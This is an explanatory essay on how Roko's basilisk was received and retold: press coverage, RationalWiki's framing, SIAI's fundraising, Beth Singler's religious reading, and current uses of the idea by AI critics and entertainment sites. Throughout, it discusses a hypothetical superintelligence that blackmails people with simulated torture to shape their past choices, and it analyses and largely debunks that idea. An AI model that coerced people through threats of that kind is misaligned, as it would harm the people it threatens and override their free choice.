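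The post *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, published on the discussion site MetaFilter on 15 June 2014, reproduced RationalWiki's description of distressed readers and included a joke that newcomers might now be in danger of eternal torture. Slate published David Auerbach's article a month later, asking in the subtitle why techno-futurists were "so freaked out" by the basilisk. Rob Bensinger, who announced the end of LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk in 2015, complained that Auerbach had not addressed how many of the site's members, if any, believed in it.

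Also in 2014, Business Insider's writer concluded that "you better help the robots make the world a better place", because otherwise they would kill you. The site Outer Places said Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an all-powerful AI. In 2018, a character in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* gave the same reason for joining an AI project. The Conversation presented it as a dilemma in which people who help the AI guarantee their own obsolescence and people who refuse risk eternal punishment.

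These writers all left out Roko's conclusion. In October 2015 Bensinger pointed out that Roko had argued against building an AI that would behave like this. RationalWiki's editors had introduced the basilisk as an argument used to persuade people to support ideas about the singularity "or even donate money". Bensinger noted that nobody who repeated this claim gave an example of anyone using the argument that way. He thought other sites had copied the claim from RationalWiki, which made it look better supported than it was.

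Both versions start from the premise that if people build a certain AI, it will punish those who knew about it and did too little. People who accept this premise can still reach opposite conclusions, depending on what else they assume.

| | What Roko argued | What many retellings had him argue |
|---|---|---|
| **If people build this AI** | It will punish those who gave too little | It will punish those who gave too little |
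| **Can people avoid building it?** | Yes, by giving the AI different goals | No, or the question does not come up |
| **What they should do** | Build a different AI | Help to build this one |

A writer who assumes that the AI is inevitable can easily turn Roko's warning into a recruiting pitch. Similarly, a man who warns that a proposed dam would flood the village is usually asking people to stop the dam, and neighbours who took this as advice to buy boats would misunderstand him. But buying a boat is sensible for someone who is sure the dam will be built.

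Roko's post made this mistake easier to make because it also discussed how donors might escape punishment. Bensinger was right about the purpose of the argument, but a reader who saw only the advice to donors could reasonably think that Roko wanted donors to pay.

RationalWiki's editors later softened their introduction without fully correcting it. In a version that mentions a 2020 tweet, they no longer call the basilisk "an argument used" for this purpose, but they still open by suggesting that people should weigh punishment against reward and therefore support the ideas or give money. Much further down, they explain that Roko wanted to point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan.

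### What the critics had right

The fundraising claim was plausible partly because the institute asked for money in startling terms. A speaker at one of its talks said that every $100 of funding saved about 800 lives. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the institute, argued that critics were taking this out of context. In January 2014 Anna Salamon, who had also worked there, wrote that her estimate of what a donation achieved was still high, but lower than in 2009. She added that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

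Some members gave accordingly. In April 2010, three months before Roko's post, a programmer on the forum described working an ordinary job and donating as much as possible to SIAI. The programmer had asked the institute about sharing the money with another group, and was told that giving everything to SIAI would do the most good. An outsider who knew this and heard about an AI that punished people for keeping some of their income could easily connect the two. But the institute appealed to the lives that donors could save, and nobody has produced an appeal in which it threatened them with torture.

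RationalWiki's editors have a stronger case when they say that LessWrong and Yudkowsky reject the basilisk while advocating "almost all of the premises that add up to it". Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to gain enormous power, and Roko had taken his views on copies and decision theory from Yudkowsky. According to Freethought Blogs, many LessWrong members thought that giving such an AI the right ethics was about the most important problem in the world.

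Yudkowsky had also argued in 2007 that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting a vast enough number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. That sounds like the reasoning of Roko's singleton, which tortures some people for the benefit of many more. Auerbach wrote that he worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality".

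Accepting most of an argument's premises does not commit anyone to its conclusion, because one false premise makes the argument unsound. Yudkowsky rejected the step in which a friendly AI turns to blackmail, and his answer about the dust specks does not imply it. The dust specks case is a choice between two harms, one of which must happen, whereas the singleton would create a new harm to punish a past decision. Still, outsiders were not foolish to suspect that people who accepted so many of the steps might accept the last one too.

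Yudkowsky's behaviour made this look more likely, since people do not usually respond in capitals to an argument they consider worthless. One LessWrong user believed his later explanation, that he was worried about similar arguments and not Roko's own, but conceded that Yudkowsky's original reply was ambiguous. People who repeated the reply could easily shorten it to "Roko's basilisk is dangerous", and then to "Yudkowsky thinks Roko is right".

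Yudkowsky's attempts to correct the record did not always help. When LessWrong members discussed the xkcd strip that mentioned the basilisk in 2014, he posted a long attack on RationalWiki before anyone else had brought it up. The novelist Alexander Wales replied that twelve paragraphs of this were clearly a poor way to limit the damage, even without hindsight. Another user later wondered whether the affair had been a scheme to publicise the forum, since a clever man should have known that censorship attracts attention. Bensinger thought it much more likely that Yudkowsky had been angry and in a hurry.

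Bensinger also defended decision theory, the subject Roko had borrowed from. Philosophers were arguing about Newcomb's problem long before LessWrong existed, and they still disagree about it. He compared a journalist who mocked these questions as a forum's private obsession to one who debunked string theory for readers who had never heard of it and let them think only hobbyists discussed it. This is a fair complaint about how writers presented decision theory, but it does not make Roko's use of the theory more convincing. Bensinger himself called the post an unsuccessful but imaginative attempt.

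### A religious story among people who reject religion

Almost every retelling included a comparison with religion. RationalWiki's editors advised readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Bensinger thought this habit of matching a strange idea to the nearest religious one was one reason people misread Roko.

The anthropologist Beth Singler took the likeness more seriously. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she traces how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, the scholarly term for commitments and expectations that look secular but play a religious role in people's lives. Singler finds it in people's expectation that the singularity would be a being with its own purposes, which could take an interest in what they did.

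Singler is interested in where the episode happened. Many people regard AI research as secular because it is about technology, and LessWrong's members said openly that they wanted to perfect human rationality. They contrasted this with religion, which they derided. Singler sees a tension between their atheism and their return to religious themes.

Her reading does not require many members to have believed Roko. A community can argue over a story about judgement and punishment, reject it, and still show by its choice of story what it expects from the future. Bensinger's correction therefore leaves most of her argument intact. A critic could answer that the resemblance to religion may come from the problem rather than the people, since anyone who reasons about a vastly powerful agent that might reward or punish them will repeat some of the arguments theologians have made. Choosing between these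 explanations would require knowing whether members' expectations shaped how they lived, as a religion does. The people who gave SIAI all they could spare are better evidence of that than the basilisk, which led very few people to act.

A blogger at West Coast Stat Views makes the comparison more bluntly, calling the basilisk a story about a vengeful God who casts people into hell, "nothing more, nothing less", and accusing those who fear it of believing in magic while claiming to be the true rationalists. This ignores that the AI in Roko's post punishes people to influence them, not out of anger, and that most of the supposed believers thought it would have no reason to punish anyone.

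### The dispute on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's entry on LessWrong attributed the ban to readers' nervous breakdowns. A newcomer asked rationalists to disprove this, ideally with a specific denial from Yudkowsky, so that Wikipedia's editors would accept a correction. A former Wikipedia administrator replied that editors need strong evidence to include such a claim, not to remove it. The newcomer eventually decided that the entry was accurate enough, after reading a post about troubles at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. Wikipedia's separate article on the basilisk now says that people later dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential.

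### How people use the basilisk now

Elon Musk and the musician Grimes began dating in 2018 after he discovered that she had already made the pun he was planning, "Rococo Basilisk". By then, the name was familiar enough that people could joke about it without explaining decision theory.

People who work on AI have been joking about Roko's Basilisk for years. Yudkowsky joked in 2014 that future superintelligences would simulate everyone who talked about it and condemn them to an eternity of forum posts on the subject. The next year, a LessWrong commenter complained that anybody who gave in to the threat had got a bad deal, and proposed holding out for a vast reward by threatening to build a hostile AI out of spite. An AI newsletter is now named Roko's Basilisk. Its *Interviews* (2026) includes Devi Parikh, who left Meta to co-found a company that makes AI agents, and the heads of two other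 software businesses. The editor probably didn't expect the name to frighten such people.

Critics of the AI industry use the basilisk more seriously, as a symbol of what they think the industry's leaders believe. Albert Burneko, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), brings it up in response to two engineers at the AI company Anthropic. One had written on Twitter that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the other had put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Burneko notes that most people who make such predictions go on building AI. He argues that they want the public to accept the technology as inevitable, and to discuss how to develop it instead of whether to. In his view, the basilisk "makes the future into the past" by persuading people to react to an imagined future as though it had already happened.

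This is a good criticism of the version of the basilisk most people now tell, which treats the AI as certain, or at least impossible to prevent, and leaves each person to look after himself. Burneko repeats that version, in which the wise course is to help. Roko's original argument depended on the power of choice that Burneko wants to defend, because it asked people not to build a certain kind of AI. Roko did not want to stop all AI development, though Burneko might. The engineers were not talking about punishment, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. Burneko gives no example of anyone who works on AI because of the basilisk, so the basilisk illustrates the attitude he objects to but is not evidence of it.

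In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views quoted a similar attack by Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. Brown was criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accepts that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but says the story still shows what powers they attribute to a superintelligence. He also repeats Slate's claim about readers on the point of breakdown. Brown has a point about powers, since Yudkowsky does think a superintelligence could do extraordinary things. But the basilisk also needs a particular motive, and Yudkowsky has said he sees no reason for an AI to have it. And in its popular form the basilisk is a reason to build the AI, while the book's title is a warning against building it.

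Entertainment sites still present Roko's basilisk as dangerous to read about, the idea that frightened some of Roko's first readers. IFLScience introduced it as a thought experiment "which you might regret reading about". The Croatian outlet 24sata, in an article made with the help of AI, tells readers that they have just become targets by reading it, and that the threat is real because it is logically inevitable. The article then reports that most experts scorn the idea and gives two of the main objections: the AI would be wasting energy, and a rival AI might punish people for helping the first. If either objection is right, the threat is not inevitable.

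The description of *Roko's Basilisk*, a 2026 episode of The Why Files, warns viewers that they are "already in its crosshairs". It adds that people were having nightmares within hours of the post, and that the idea inspired a cult and led to six deaths. The only nightmares anyone has traced came before the post. The deaths are presumably those investigators have linked to the group around Ziz LaSota, whose fear of AI torture is not known to have caused any of them.

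People who write these warnings evidently do not expect a future AI to act on them, or they would be doing to their audience what Yudkowsky accused Roko of doing. They also go further than Yudkowsky, who even at his angriest warned only against thinking about blackmailers in detail.

Roko Mijic tried for a time to leave LessWrong's ideas behind but has since returned to arguing about AI in public. The podcaster Liron Shapira summarises Mijic's present position in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, an undated debate between the two. Mijic thinks it is easy to give an AI the goals its makers intend, but that fighting and chaos over building a superintelligence could soon threaten humanity's survival. He thinks carrying on without AI would be even more dangerous.

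The debate spends about twelve minutes on the basilisk. Shapira's title suggests that Roko now sees some good in it, though the summary of his views doesn't mention this. In 2020 Roko said that the many-gods objection defeats the basilisk. He may hold both opinions, since someone can think that a scheme of threats and rewards would be useful if it worked, but that it doesn't.
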